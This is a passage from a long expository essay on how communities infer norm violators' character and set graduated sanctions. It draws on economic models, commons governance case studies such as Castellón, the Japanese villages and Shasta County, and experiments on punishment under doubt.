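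At the low-crime equilibrium in Rasmusen's second model, removing committed defectors increases the penalty. Every convict there is a committed defector, so having fewer of them doesn't improve anyone's opinion of convicts, but it does improve the average worker without a conviction. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, violators are a mixture, so removing the worst improves the average violator and reduces stigma. A smaller share of defectors can therefore make stigma harsher or milder, depending on whether the people who still violate the norm are better than those who have gone.

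Official penalties should be milder where social pressure is strong. Bénabou and Tirole calculate that, if penalties cost nothing to administer, the best penalty equals the harm a violation does to others minus the social pressure against it. It should be largest when about half the population complies, because social pressure is weakest then. A fine also changes behaviour more when compliance is already high, because every extra person who complies increases the stigma on those who don't.

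### Evidence from the British poll tax

In 1990, Margaret Thatcher's government replaced Britain's local property tax with a poll tax, a flat charge on nearly every adult. Many people thought it unfair, and protesters organised a campaign of non-payment. The government scrapped it after three years and returned to a tax based on property values.

In *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, Besley, Jensen and Persson (2023) used this episode to test a version of Bénabou and Tirole's model. They measured evasion as the share of tax due that went uncollected in 346 councils in England and Wales from 1980 to 2009. Evasion averaged 2.8 per cent before the poll tax and rose to between 10 and 15 per cent during it. It was still 6.3 per cent in the first two years after the poll tax ended.

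Evasion took time to return to normal after the poll tax ended. If people had evaded only because they hated the tax, it should have returned to normal immediately. Besley and colleagues explain the delay by supposing that people judge tax evaders by how common evasion was the year before. High evasion in one year weakens the stigma in the next, so some of the excess evasion carries over. If 80 per cent carried over each year, for example, an excess of 10 percentage points would take about ten years to shrink to 1.

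A comparison between councils supports this explanation. Besley and colleagues divided them into those where evasion had risen most and those where it had risen least, after allowing for differences in income, housing, politics and the size of the tax. Evasion was similar in the two groups throughout the 1980s. After the poll tax ended, it was reliably higher in the first group until 2002, even though both groups now had the same kind of tax.

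Besley and colleagues also looked for other causes. The first group did not raise taxes more afterwards or take a smaller share of late payers to court. Its businesses paid a separate local tax and showed no similar pattern of evasion, so the councils were probably not just worse at collecting money. The total loss was between £3.9 billion and £5.5 billion in 2009 prices, and about half of it came after the poll tax ended.

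The evidence for lasting damage is strong, but the evidence that stigma caused it is weaker, because nobody measured what people thought of evaders. Residents who had stopped paying may instead have stayed angry with their council or got used to not paying. Besley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every other explanation. The poll tax also doesn't test the other half of Bénabou and Tirole's theory, that honour is strong when few people comply, because evasion never reached 50 per cent in any council.

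Accounts differ on how long the effect lasted. Besley, Jensen and Persson (2015), in *Norms of tax compliance*, estimate that recovery took about ten years. Bénabou and Tirole say that evasion remained above its old level until at least 2009, but on Besley and colleagues' measure it was 2.69 per cent that year, slightly below the earlier average.

That earlier summary also reports a test of whether enforcement works better where compliance is high. Single-party councils enforced taxes more forcefully than coalitions did, so the researchers compared what happened when narrow election results switched councils between the two. The same increase in enforcement reduced evasion more in councils where evasion had been lower under the poll tax, as the model predicts.

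### When people only suspect a violation

Bénabou and Tirole's model suggests that full compliance should be easy to maintain, since stigma is greatest when violations are rarest. Garcia and Wei (2013), in *On Social Sanctions and Beliefs*, conclude the opposite for violations that nobody can observe directly. They published a later version as *On social norms and beliefs* (2021).

Their example is pollution. Each firm either pays to meet a legal standard or violates it. The public knows the overall violation rate, *v*, but not which firms are responsible. It receives an alarm about some firms, such as a complaint about a smell. Violators set off alarms more often than compliant firms do, but some alarms are false. People use Bayes' rule to work out the probability that a firm is a violator, and the firm's managers lose reputation in proportion. Garcia and Wei also assume that a violation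 matters less to people when it is common, so the loss is multiplied by 1 − *v*. A firm that violates the standard can therefore expect to lose more than a compliant one by

(violators' alarm rate − compliant firms' alarm rate) × (posterior after an alarm − posterior without one) × (1 − v)

Suppose 90 per cent of violators set off an alarm and so do 10 per cent of compliant firms.

| Violation rate | Probability that a firm with an alarm is a violator | Extra expected sanction for violating |
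|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 23% | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

If every firm complies, the public knows that every alarm is false. A firm that starts to pollute will set off an alarm, but people will dismiss the alarm as another mistake. The expected sanction is zero, so polluting is profitable and full compliance can't last. Garcia and Wei call this a "belief curse".

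If complying costs 0.30, firms begin to violate the standard, and the violation rate settles at 7 per cent. It can also settle at 100 per cent, where people learn nothing new from an alarm and nobody minds a violation. The tipping point between the two is 53 per cent. If complying costs more than 0.43, no level of suspicion makes compliance worthwhile, and every firm violates the standard. With perfect observation, full compliance could last at any cost below 1.

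More accurate alarms reduce violations in some groups. If 99 per cent of violators and only 1 per cent of compliant firms set them off, the lower equilibrium falls from 7 per cent to under half of 1 per cent, and the tipping point rises to 69 per cent. But a group in which everyone already violates the standard does not change. Garcia and Wei think corruption may persist in this way because people know that most officials are corrupt and no longer hold it against any of them.

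Careful reasoning about alarms is part of the problem, because Garcia and Wei find that full compliance can survive if people take every alarm at face value. In the example, a firm that violated the standard while all others complied would then face an extra expected sanction of 0.80, well above the cost of complying. But people would also have to condemn the innocent 10 per cent of firms that had false alarms. The members of Green and Porter's cartel faced the same choice, and they started price wars even though they knew nobody had cheated.

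### Why both results can be true

Bénabou and Tirole ask how badly people think of a known norm violator, while Garcia and Wei ask how likely people are to believe that a suspect broke the norm. In a village where theft is rare, neighbours may think very badly of a proven thief but give an accused farmer the benefit of the doubt.

Missed violations are not enough to cause the belief curse. Besley and colleagues extended Bénabou and Tirole's model to evaders who sometimes escape notice, though nobody falsely accuses an honest taxpayer. The expected social pressure is then

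chance of being noticed × (1 − θ) / (1 − αθ) × (difference between the average complier and the average violator)

where θ is the share who evade and α the chance that others notice an evader. The middle factor is the same as in Rasmusen's wage penalty, and it approaches 1 as violations become rare. An evader who is noticed is certainly an evader, however few there are, so the stigma remains strong.

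False accusations cause the difference. The table shows the expected social pressure in standard deviations. It is an original calculation that combines Bénabou and Tirole's bell curve with Garcia and Wei's false alarms, but leaves out their assumption that people mind common violations less.

| Violation rate | Everyone sees every violation | 10% of violations go unnoticed | 10% go unnoticed and 10% of compliers are falsely accused |
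|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.60 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 1.94 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 2.69 | 2.42 | 0.18 |

Pressure rises in the first two columns as violations become rarer, but falls in the third. If 1 per cent of people violate the norm, a group of 1,000 includes 10 violators. Others accuse 9 of them, along with 99 of the 990 people who complied. Only one in twelve of the accused did anything wrong, so an accusation does little harm to anyone's reputation.

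A group that has nearly eliminated violations should therefore worry more about false accusations than about the violations it misses. In the bottom right-hand case, noticing every violation would raise the pressure only from 0.18 to 0.22, while cutting false accusations from 10 to 1 per cent would raise it to 1.14. The judges in Mula had an advantage because a flooded field left little doubt that someone had stolen water.

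## What to do after a second violation, and when to restore standing

On a canal where 5 per cent of the farmers are committed defectors, one theft in a normal month raises the probability that the thief is one of them to 0.30. If the thief steals again the following month, the probability rises to 0.77; otherwise, it falls to 0.09.

Neighbours can work this out by multiplying the odds once for every month they observe:

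posterior odds = prior odds × (d/c for each month with a theft) × ((1 − d)/(1 − c) for each month without one)

With d at 0.8 and c at 0.1, a theft multiplies the odds by 8 and a clean month multiplies them by 2/9. The odds start at 1 to 19, so two thefts bring them to 64 to 19.

Two clean months outweigh one theft, since 8 × 2/9 × 2/9 is only about 0.4. Forgiveness can be this quick because a committed defector on this canal has a chance to steal in most months, so a clean month usually means passing one up. If chances were ten times rarer (d = 0.08 and c = 0.01), a theft would count just as much against the thief, but it would take 29 clean months to outweigh it. Neighbours should therefore count the chances a thief has passed up rather than the time since the theft, so a winter when the canal is dry shouldn't restore anyone's standing.

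### When two thefts have one cause

These calculations treat each month as independent evidence, which is wrong if one bad season leads to several thefts. Suppose a conditional cooperator steals in 5 per cent of months in nine seasons out of ten, but in 55 per cent of months in the tenth, when a crop fails. The average is still 10 per cent, so a first theft raises the odds that the farmer is a committed defector by as much as before. But it also makes it more likely that the season is a bad one, so the chance that a conditional cooperator will steal again next month rises from 0.10 to about 0.33. A second theft in the same season then multiplies the odds of committed defection by only 2.5, and the posterior reaches 0.51 instead of 0.77. If the second theft comes in a different season, the posterior is still 0.77.

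Repeated thefts are even weaker evidence when neighbours can see the cause themselves. In a drought that raises c to 0.4, two thefts bring the posterior to only 0.17, which is lower than after one theft in a normal month.

Villagers in Yamanaka, Japan, seem to have reasoned like this during the depression of the 1930s. Elinor Ostrom retells the story, from research by Margaret McKean, in *Governing the commons* (Ostrom, 1990). Almost everyone was sneaking into the common forest at night and cutting trees larger than the rules allowed. Inspectors who saw them kept quiet, partly from sympathy and partly because they were confident that the trouble would pass. The violators took only what they desperately needed.

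During a severe drought in the village of Shiwa, by contrast, even the guards were tempted to break the dikes and take water, so all the adult men patrolled together every night until the emergency was over. A violation during a shared hardship is weaker evidence about the violator, but it is no less harmful.

### Why wait for a second violation?

The table follows 1,000 farmers over two normal months, treating the months as independent.

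| | Committed defectors | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| In the population | 50 | 950 |
| Steal in the first month | 40 | 95 |
| Steal again in the second | 32 | About 10 |

Expelling everyone who steals once would remove 95 conditional cooperators along with 40 committed defectors. Waiting for a second theft spares about 85 of the 95 and still removes 32 of the 40. If bad seasons cause runs of thefts, as in the example above, about 31 conditional cooperators would steal twice, so waiting would spare fewer of them.

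A farmer whose partner has stolen once may do better to watch for another month than to replace the partner at once. With the payoffs used earlier for guarding partners, the partner is now worth 3.0, and a newcomer is worth 3.5 after subtracting the loss from switching. There is a 31 per cent chance that the partner steals again within the month, in which case the farmer takes the newcomer. Otherwise the farmer keeps the partner, who is then worth 5.1. The average is 4.6, about 1.1 more than from switching at once, so a month's probation is worthwhile unless the expected loss from a theft during that month is larger.

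This is a case for starting mild that rests entirely on inference. Groups that start mild in practice often have other reasons.

### Escalating penalties on shared land and water

Ostrom uses the term "graduated sanctions" for penalties that start low and rise with the seriousness and context of the offence. In the written codes of three Japanese villages that McKean studied (Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka), penalties also depended on the offender's past behaviour. Mounted "detectives" patrolled the common land, and for an occasional infraction they could demand cash and sake for themselves. The village confiscated the illegal harvest, along with the offender's tools and horses, which the owner had to pay a fine to recover. Fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on the offence and how willingly the offender made amends. The most serious penalties were complete ostracism and,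 finally, banishment.

The villages also took good excuses into account. A detective in Hirano once found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles on closed land. They thought the headman had set the opening date too late to save their vegetables. Their fine was a donation to the village school instead of the usual sake.

The second case is Castellón, where Glick studied officials' records of fines for water offences. The records list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Officials could impose high fines, but the actual fines were a few pennies at most and varied with the gravity of the offence and general economic conditions. Ostrom estimates that farmers had about 25,000 chances a year to steal water, and the records show about 200 thefts.

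About two thirds of the offenders in a year appear only once. Among the rest, 41 per cent appear twice and 12 per cent more than five times. These figures imply roughly ten people a year with more than five entries. If all of the town's 1,000 or so households had been equally likely to offend, there would almost never have been even one such person. So people differed a good deal in how likely they were to offend, though not necessarily because of their character. In 1486 one farmer accused others of theft 5 times and was accused 13 times, and 10 of these 18 incidents were between members of the same two families. Repeated entries in a feud are not independent evidence that someone would steal from anybody else.

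Castellón is good evidence that a system with mild fines can last. It gives little support to escalating penalties, because even repeat thieves there escaped large fines. The Japanese codes support Ostrom's principle much better.

Ostrom's explanation is partly that catching a neighbour with a good record reveals little, because everyone already knows that basically reliable people sometimes give in to strong temptation. Others can still safely assume that the neighbour will mostly keep the rules in future. Ostrom also stresses how punishment affects the offender. A heavy fine on someone in unusual trouble may cause resentment and make that person less willing to comply later, whereas a small one is a reminder that others are watching and that the rules still apply to everybody. The person imposing the penalty may also want the same leniency one day. Repeat offenders get harsher treatment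 to stop them and to deter anyone who might copy them.

Mistakes are another reason to increase sanctions gradually. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review, describes a graduated sanction as one that increases with a person's number of past violations, and contrasts it with a grim trigger, which a single false report can set off. If each of 100 farmers has a 1 per cent chance of an accident in a month, a grim trigger has a 63 per cent chance of being set off in the first month.

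### Getting even in Shasta County

In rural Shasta County, California, cattle often stray onto other people's land. The law on who must pay depends on where this happens, but the law professor Robert Ellickson found in *Of Coase & Cattle* (1986) that residents mostly ignored it. Nearly everyone agreed that owners were responsible for their animals and that a neighbour should put up with minor damage from an isolated incident. The proper response was to phone the owner, which people regarded as a favour. The owner was then expected to apologise and fetch the animal quickly, and to make up for any significant damage. *The Irrelevance of Law*, Reason's review of Ellickson's later book, mentions an owner who helped to replant a plot of tomatoes.

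If the trespasses continued, the response became harsher:

1. Neighbours gossiped about the owner. For most people this was enough.
2. They drove the cattle somewhere very inconvenient, or threatened to kill them. Six landowners told Ellickson that they had made such threats.
3. Some hurt the animals. Ellickson learned of two people who had shot trespassing cattle, and one rancher said he had castrated a bull. Killing the animals was a crime, but residents thought it justified after a warning.
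4. A few, mainly newcomers with small plots, complained to county officials. Claims for money came next, and lawsuits last of all.

Residents described this as getting even, not as finding out what kind of person the owner was. They kept rough mental accounts of what each neighbour owed, and expected small trespasses to balance out over the years. The accounts covered everything neighbours did for each other, so a rancher whose cattle ate some hay might be even with a farmer who had used some of the rancher's water. Under Bayes' rule, a favour over water would not cancel the evidence from a trespass in this way. Some people preferred to be owed. When Frank Ellis's cattle ate $300 to $500 worth of Larry Brennan's hay, Brennan turned down Ellis's offer of replacement hay, partly because being owed gave him more influence over Ellis.

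Ellis is also the nearest thing in the study to a committed defector. Gossip among his neighbours had no effect on him, so they complained to the cattlemen's association, wrongly thinking that he must care what other ranchers thought. One resident said that people had responded by stealing Ellis's cattle. Even if nobody was trying to infer Ellis's type, the escalation sorted owners by type, because conditional cooperators and most strategic players stopped at the apology or the gossip, and only someone indifferent to both went on to the later stages.

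### Losing the protection of the village

Fijian villagers on Yasawa Island meet at least once a week for communal work such as building and preparing feasts, as Bhui, Chudek and Henrich describe in *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation*. In the rare cases where somebody persistently fails to contribute, gossip damages that person's reputation, and then someone, often with an old grudge, may steal their crops. Villagers would normally investigate a theft, but they ignore it when the victim has a bad reputation.

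Bhui and colleagues again explain this by who has to give something up to punish, not by inference about the violator's type. The thief keeps the crops, so nobody has to make a sacrifice to punish, and in experiments Yasawans are generally unwilling to pay to punish anyone. But reserving this treatment for persistent non-contributors has the same effect as requiring a high posterior probability that someone is a committed defector before punishing them, because someone who misses a single work day keeps the village's protection.

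In Bhui and colleagues' model, robbing someone gives the thief a bad reputation only if the victim has a good one; otherwise the thief's reputation doesn't change. People can regain a good reputation by contributing to the community at their own expense. The system works best when theft hurts the victim a lot and benefits the thief only a little. More frequent chances to repair a reputation bring the community more contributions but make the system harder to maintain, probably because people have less to fear from a bad reputation they can soon repair.

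### A record that is too bad to be accidental

Rubinstein's *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (1979) considers offences that may be accidents, as when a taxpayer omits income and says he forgot. A court has to choose between punishing innocent people and giving up deterrence if the situation arises only once, but it can use the person's record if the situation keeps recurring.

Rubinstein's court knows how often the act happens by accident, a rate written α. When someone commits the act again, the court punishes it only if the share of earlier periods in which that person committed it is above

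α + √(2kα(1 − α) ln(ln t) / t)

where *t* is the number of earlier periods and *k* is any number above 1. The second part is a margin for bad luck. The table sets α at 10 per cent and *k* at 1.1.

| Months on record | Accidents expected | Most violations the court tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 2 (17%) |
| 120 | 12 | 18 (15%) |
| 600 | 60 | 74 (12%) |

The margin shrinks because luck evens out over a long record. Rasmusen's (2001) notes on the article explain that after 1,000 repetitions, an average even slightly above the accident rate is strong evidence of deliberate offending. A fixed margin would let a person deliberately offend a little less often than it allowed and almost never be punished. With no margin, the court would keep punishing innocent people forever. Rubinstein proves that with the shrinking margin, an innocent person is punished only a limited number of times over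 an endless future, and nobody can raise their long-run average payoff by offending on purpose.

A group that relies on the posterior alone can miss a strategic player, such as a farmer who steals every third month. Each three-month cycle multiplies the odds of committed defection by about 0.4, because one theft in three months fits a rate of 10 per cent better than a rate of 80. After a year, neighbours who consider only the two original kinds of farmer will put the probability at around 0.001. They will be more and more confident that the farmer is a conditional cooperator, even though he steals more than three times as often as a conditional cooperator would. Rubinstein's court would punish his next theft, since four in a year is above the limit of two. So a group that faces strategic players should compare a farmer's record with the normal accident rate as well as calculating a posterior.

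Rubinstein's players care only about their average payoff over an endless future, so a few violations at the start don't matter to them as they would to people who live on a canal for a few decades. The court must also know the accident rate, which is the same problem as estimating c. And because everyone behaves well in this equilibrium, the few people the court punishes are all innocent, like the members of Green and Porter's cartel.

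### The cheap first violation

Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1991), in *A Model of Fines for Repeat Offenders*, assume that each person can commit up to two offences, each with its own fine. People who are strongly inclined to offend expect to commit the second offence, so they take its fine into account when deciding whether to commit the first. A higher second fine therefore falls more heavily on the people most inclined to offend, even though the court can't identify them in advance.

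The obvious objection to any such scheme is that every defector gets one violation with only a light punishment. In a made-up example, a strategic player can gain 5 from a theft in each of two seasons, and the court catches every theft.

| Fine for a first theft, then for a second | Thefts by the strategic player | Fine for one accidental violation |
|---|---|---|
| 2, then 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6, then 6 | 0 | 6 |
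| 2, then 8 | 1 | 2 |

Escalation is better than a uniformly mild fine, but it doesn't stop the first theft as a uniformly heavy one would. It is worth accepting that theft only if

strategic players who would steal once × harm from a theft < accidental first offenders × harm from punishing one too heavily

The best reply is that the court can also take back the gain, as in Mula and the Japanese villages. If the thief in the example had to give up the 5 and pay the fine of 2, even a first theft would lose money. This works only if the court catches most thieves. If it caught only half, a first theft would still gain 1.5 on average.

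Donna and Espín-Sánchez point out that the small fine applies only to a first theft. This also gives people who expect hard times later a reason not to steal now, but it doesn't deter someone about to leave the district. Where villages don't share records, a thief who moves can start again with a clean record.

The objection to starting with a mild punishment matters less than it seems for committed defectors, because only exclusion would stop them, and the loss from delaying exclusion is limited to what they take before the second violation. But a mild start makes no sense when a single violation could be disastrous, as it could be if the person holds the key to a reservoir.

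### Other meanings of graduated punishment

Some models of graduated punishment don't use a record of past violations. In *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous* (Iwasa and Lee, 2013), the fine grows with the size of the offence. *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020) reports that Iwasa and Lee showed such fines may maximise everyone's total payoff, but that their model has no punishment costs and does not let strategies evolve.

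A scale of fines may be needed because people gain different amounts from breaking a rule. If every farmer gained 4 from taking too much water, a flat fine of 5 would stop them all. But if one farmer gained 6 from the first extra hour, the flat fine wouldn't stop that farmer from taking it, or from going on to take ten. A fine for each extra hour gives even a determined offender a reason to take less.

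In Couto and colleagues' model, the fine depends on how many people in the group defect. Players must reach a target together or risk losing everything, as in climate agreements, and some pay a tax to support an institution that fines defectors. When the risk of disaster was low, groups reached the target more than three times as often when both the fine and the tax rose with the number of defectors as when both were fixed. Graduated fines alone produced more cooperators but few extra people willing to pay for the institution. More people were willing to pay when the tax was also lower with fewer defectors.

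Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, found that strict punishment was more effective than graduated punishment when people dealt only with their neighbours, but less effective when they met at random. Under strict punishment, anyone who falls short of a neighbour's standard suffers the full penalty. When one person raises their standard, their neighbours have to cooperate more, and high standards and high cooperation then spread together.

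None of these results shows that a second offence deserves a heavier penalty than an identical first one. A heavier penalty is justified only if the record is evidence about the offender, as in Rubinstein's model, or if the higher fine deters the people most likely to reoffend.

### Look twice, forgive once

When people form private opinions from single actions, one mistaken observation can lead to a chain of disagreements. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) models observers who each look at several actions by the same person before deciding whether that person is good. Cooperation survived without gossip or public verdicts, provided observers tolerated some bad actions. The researchers call the simplest version of this rule "look twice, forgive once". Kawakatsu told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's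 news site, that people often judge someone by whether their actions are mostly good or mostly bad.

The table shows the effect when observers independently misread 5 per cent of actions.

| Rule | A person who always helps seems bad | Two observers disagree about that person | A person who never helps seems good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one action | 5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| Look at two, forgive one bad action | 0.25% | 0.5% | 9.75% |
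| Look at two, forgive none | 9.75% | 17.6% | 0.25% |

Looking at two of a person's actions and forgiving a single bad one almost eliminates disagreement about people who always help, but it also doubles how many people who never help are judged good. Looking at two actions without forgiving either produces more disagreement than looking at one. When Michel-Mata and colleagues let the rule evolve, selection favoured several observations and tolerant judgements, but individuals typically didn't use all the available information, even though using it carried no penalty.

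Bayes' rule leads to a similar policy on the canal. One theft and one clean month multiply the odds that a partner is a committed defector by 1.8. With a switching cost of 2, replacing a partner is never worthwhile, whatever the share of defectors, unless the evidence multiplies those odds by more than 2.25. A farmer should therefore always keep a partner with this mixed record. Two thefts multiply the odds by 64, well above this threshold. Similarly, Heller and Mohlin's players always punish two observed defections but only sometimes punish one.

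*Reputation or personal experience?* describes a related strategy in which people refuse to cooperate with someone only when that person's reputation and their own experience of that person are both bad. In the simulations, cooperation was more resilient when people could use both kinds of information. The strategy works only if the reputation isn't just their own complaint repeated back to them as gossip.

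An offender can also supply new evidence by making amends. A committed defector would seldom pay for stolen water before anyone demanded it, and the Japanese villages reduced fines for farmers who did. But once payment is compulsory, everybody pays, so neighbours learn little from it.

### Erasing old violations

If a thief has since had many chances to steal and taken none, erasing the old theft from the record loses almost no information. Erasing it sooner changes what people infer about everyone, including those whose thefts are still on record.

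Suppose a village has a public list of thieves that doesn't show how often each one stole. The table shows the same 1,000 farmers after two months.

| | List includes anyone who stole | List drops people who stole only once |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers on the list | About 229 | About 42 |
| Posterior for someone on the list | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Posterior for someone not on it | Under 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Stigma | 0.21 | 0.75 |

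Removing people who stole only once from the list more than triples the stigma for those who remain, because most of the people removed are conditional cooperators. This reverses the dilution that Mungan described. Farmers who never stole lose a little, since they now share a clean record with people who stole once.

The calculation assumes behaviour stays the same, but people may steal more readily if they know the village will hide a first theft. Simundza (2016), in *When Should Governments Reveal Criminal Histories?*, models this response. Some people in the model never commit crimes. The others meet criminal opportunities of varying value and take the ones worth the risk. The government makes a person's record public after either the first conviction or the second. The next table gives the results for these potential offenders, using Simundza's main set of numbers.

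| | Public after the first conviction | Public after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities taken with no convictions | 35% | 43% |
| Opportunities taken with one conviction | 28% | 8% |
| Opportunities taken with two or more | 28% | 28% |
| Share with a public record | 40% | 9% |
| Opportunities taken overall | 32% | 29% |

Hiding the first conviction encourages first offences, as the objection to mild first penalties predicts. But people with one hidden conviction still have a reputation to lose, and the police watch them more closely. This makes them very cautious, and in this example their caution more than makes up for the extra first offences.

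Employers can't tell a person with a hidden conviction from one who has never offended. As in Rasmusen's model, this lowers the wage for a clean record. The wage of known offenders stays the same, so stigma shrinks, but only by about 5 per cent with these numbers. Mungan's mechanism doesn't raise stigma here because known offenders behave the same way under both policies.

The advantage of hiding the first conviction is easily lost. In the example, the police have a 10 per cent chance of catching a crime by someone with no convictions and a 17.5 per cent chance if the person has one hidden conviction. If the second figure falls to 14 per cent, people with a hidden conviction take 22 per cent of their opportunities to offend instead of 8 per cent, and the overall share taken rises to 36 per cent, which is higher than under the strict policy. Leniency also does slightly worse than the strict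 policy when potential offenders have shorter criminal careers (47 per cent of opportunities taken, against 45 per cent), because fewer of them reach the stage of having one conviction and a reputation to protect.

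## How to test whether people punish this way

A test needs situations in which judging an offender's character would lead to different sanctions than anger, custom or deterrence would. Heavier fines for repeat offenders don't show that judges estimate character, because any of the other three could lead to the same fines.

### What each explanation predicts

There are at least four rival explanations. People may retaliate, hurting the violator roughly as much as the violation hurt them. They may conform, punishing whatever is unusual in their group or whatever others punish. They may want to deter later violations by the violator or others. *Punishment*, a review, notes that bystanders who see someone punish a cheat may be less willing to cheat the punisher. Or people may feel that the act deserves a penalty because of what the violator meant to do, regardless of what the violator is likely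 to do next.

The table shows how the sanction for one violation should change under each explanation.

| Change in the situation | Estimating type | Retaliation | Conformity | Deterrence | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm was probably an accident | Milder | Same | Same | Same, if more care would have prevented it | Milder |
| There are more committed defectors, and cooperators still rarely violate | Harsher | Same | Milder | Same | Same |
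| Conditional cooperators violate more often | Milder | Same | Milder | Same | Same, unless they have an excuse |
| Other people punish more | Same | Same | Harsher | Same or milder | Same |

The best test is to make committed defectors more common, because only people who consider how likely a violator is to be one should then punish more harshly. Most experimenters have instead studied accidents, which people would also punish more mildly if they punished according to what violators deserve.

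The prediction applies to disapproval, and to leaving a violator when the alternative is to manage alone. It doesn't apply to replacing the violator with a random newcomer, because the newcomer is also more likely to be a defector when defectors are common.

People who estimate whether a violator is a committed defector should also rely on that estimate more when they decide whether to leave than when they set a fine, because it matters for avoiding bad partners but not for deterrence.

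### Punishing bad luck

Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, separated players' intentions from the outcomes. One player divided $10 with a partner by choosing and rolling one of three dice. On the selfish die, four faces gave the roller everything, one split the money equally and one gave it all to the partner. The fair die had four faces for an equal split, and the generous die had four that gave the partner everything. The partner could then add up to $9 to the roller's money or take up to $9 away, without changing their own payoff. The study had 180 subjects, with 30 pairs in each of three versions.

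The choice of die shows what the roller wanted, and the result of the roll is luck. A partner who cared only about the roller's character would respond only to the choice of die. None of the 30 partners did so. Eleven responded only to the result, 14 to both, and five gave the same response to everything. On average, choosing the selfish die instead of the fair one cost the roller $1.47, and rolling a selfish result instead of an equal one cost $4.29.

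In another version, the roller had a single die with equal chances of all three results, so the roller had no choice. Partners still treated the roller $2.17 worse after a selfish result than after an equal one, presumably to even out the money. The other $2.12 of the $4.29 difference appeared only when the roller had some control. Cushman and colleagues suggest that punishing accidents can teach people to avoid causing them, which would be a form of deterrence. The players would never meet again, so partners had nobody to teach, but people may bring the habit from everyday life.

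In the third version, rollers chose directly how to divide the money, and a selfish division cost them $5.77 more than an equal one. The three effects from the other versions ($1.47, $2.17 and $2.12) add up to almost the same amount, $5.76. Only the $1.47 effect of intention, about a quarter of the total, could come from judging character, and desert explains that effect equally well.

### Fining a partner or leaving

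Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, used a similar game to compare two sanctions. The roller divided $4 using either a selfish die, which had a two in three chance of giving the roller everything, or a fair die, which had a two in three chance of an equal split. Some partners could add or subtract up to $2. Others could play a second round with the same roller or switch to a new one. The 117 participants included 31 partners with each kind of sanction.

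| | Partners who could fine or reward | Partners who could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to the choice of die | 14 of 31 | 24 of 31 |
| Responded to the result | 14 of 31 | 8 of 31 |
| Responded to neither | 12 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

(Some partners responded to both.)

Partners who could leave judged the roller mostly by the die, as they should if they were choosing someone for the next round. The evidence that they relied less on the result than partners who could fine is weaker. Among the partners alone, that difference was statistically reliable only after Martin and Cushman excluded people who responded to neither the die nor the result. Most of the people excluded from the fining group had given every roller the full $2 reward. When Martin and Cushman added the rollers' answers about what they would have done as partners, the difference was reliable with or without the exclusions.

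Another weakness of the comparison is that partners who could leave had a second round to think about, while those who could fine did not. Martin and Cushman had tried a two-round version with fines, but almost nobody used them, for fear that the roller would retaliate. People may therefore have looked at intentions because they expected another round, rather than because of the kind of sanction they had.

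A public goods game at Indiana University avoids this problem by offering both sanctions at once. The 351 undergraduates played with four computer-controlled players. After each player chose a contribution, the computer raised or lowered it by two to four points, and everyone saw both the intended and the actual amount. The students could then fine a player, or exclude the player and get a new one. Fines depended more on what the player had actually contributed, while exclusion depended more on what the player had meant to contribute.

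In a follow-up with 258 undergraduates, some computer players gave more after a fine, as a strategic player would. Others kept giving little however often they were fined, much like committed defectors. In one case, a player meant to give one point, gave two, and came out eight points ahead of the student. The researchers estimate that the student was about 25 percentage points less likely to exclude this player if it responded to fines than if it didn't. Students who didn't exclude the player were about 17 points more likely to fine it if it responded to fines. The difference in exclusion was statistically clear in only about a quarter of the situations compared, but it was in the same direction in nearly all of them.

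This is some of the best evidence that people choose a sanction to suit the type of violator, because people who punished only according to desert would have no reason to treat two identical contributions differently. But students also conformed to the computer players. When deciding whom to exclude, they gave actual contributions more weight if the computer players punished only on actual contributions than if they punished on intentions, though their fines hardly changed.

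### Punishing on a doubtful report

Players in these games knew exactly what had happened. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni instead varied how accurately players were told what others had contributed. Their 192 subjects played a ten-round public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round. In three versions, players could pay one token to take three from somebody else. The reports of contributions were always accurate in one of these versions, 90 per cent accurate in another and 50 per cent accurate in the third.

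| Accuracy of reports | How often players punished | Average points when they did | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.8% | 2.20 | 16.8 |
| 90% | 17.5% | 2.07 | 16.4 |
| 50% | 25.2% | 1.84 | 11.3 |

Players punished about twice as often at 50 per cent accuracy as at 100 per cent, though a little more mildly each time. The researchers had expected doubt to make people less willing to punish.

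This doesn't prove that they ignored the doubt, because false reports also make more people look like free riders. Once the researchers accounted for how far each reported contribution fell below the punisher's own, the three versions no longer differed reliably in overall punishment. The researchers also estimated that, compared with accurate reports, each extra token of shortfall raised punishment by about a quarter less when reports were 90 per cent accurate and by two thirds less when they were 50 per cent accurate. However, players whose reports were 50 per cent accurate punished small shortfalls more than players with accurate reports did.

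It is hard to say whether players allowed enough for error, because the right allowance varies between reports and depends on what players believed about the rest of the group. A false report was equally likely to show any of the 20 other possible contributions. At 50 per cent accuracy, a report of zero would be 83 per cent likely to be true if a fifth of the players gave nothing, but a report of three tokens would be only 17 per cent likely to be true if one player in a hundred gave that amount.

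The damage is clearer. For each punishment point they received, free riders gave about 0.7 tokens more in the next round, but people who had given at least the average gave about 0.5 tokens less. When the reports were 50 per cent accurate, players earned an average of 31.2 tokens a round if they could punish each other and about 35 if they could not.

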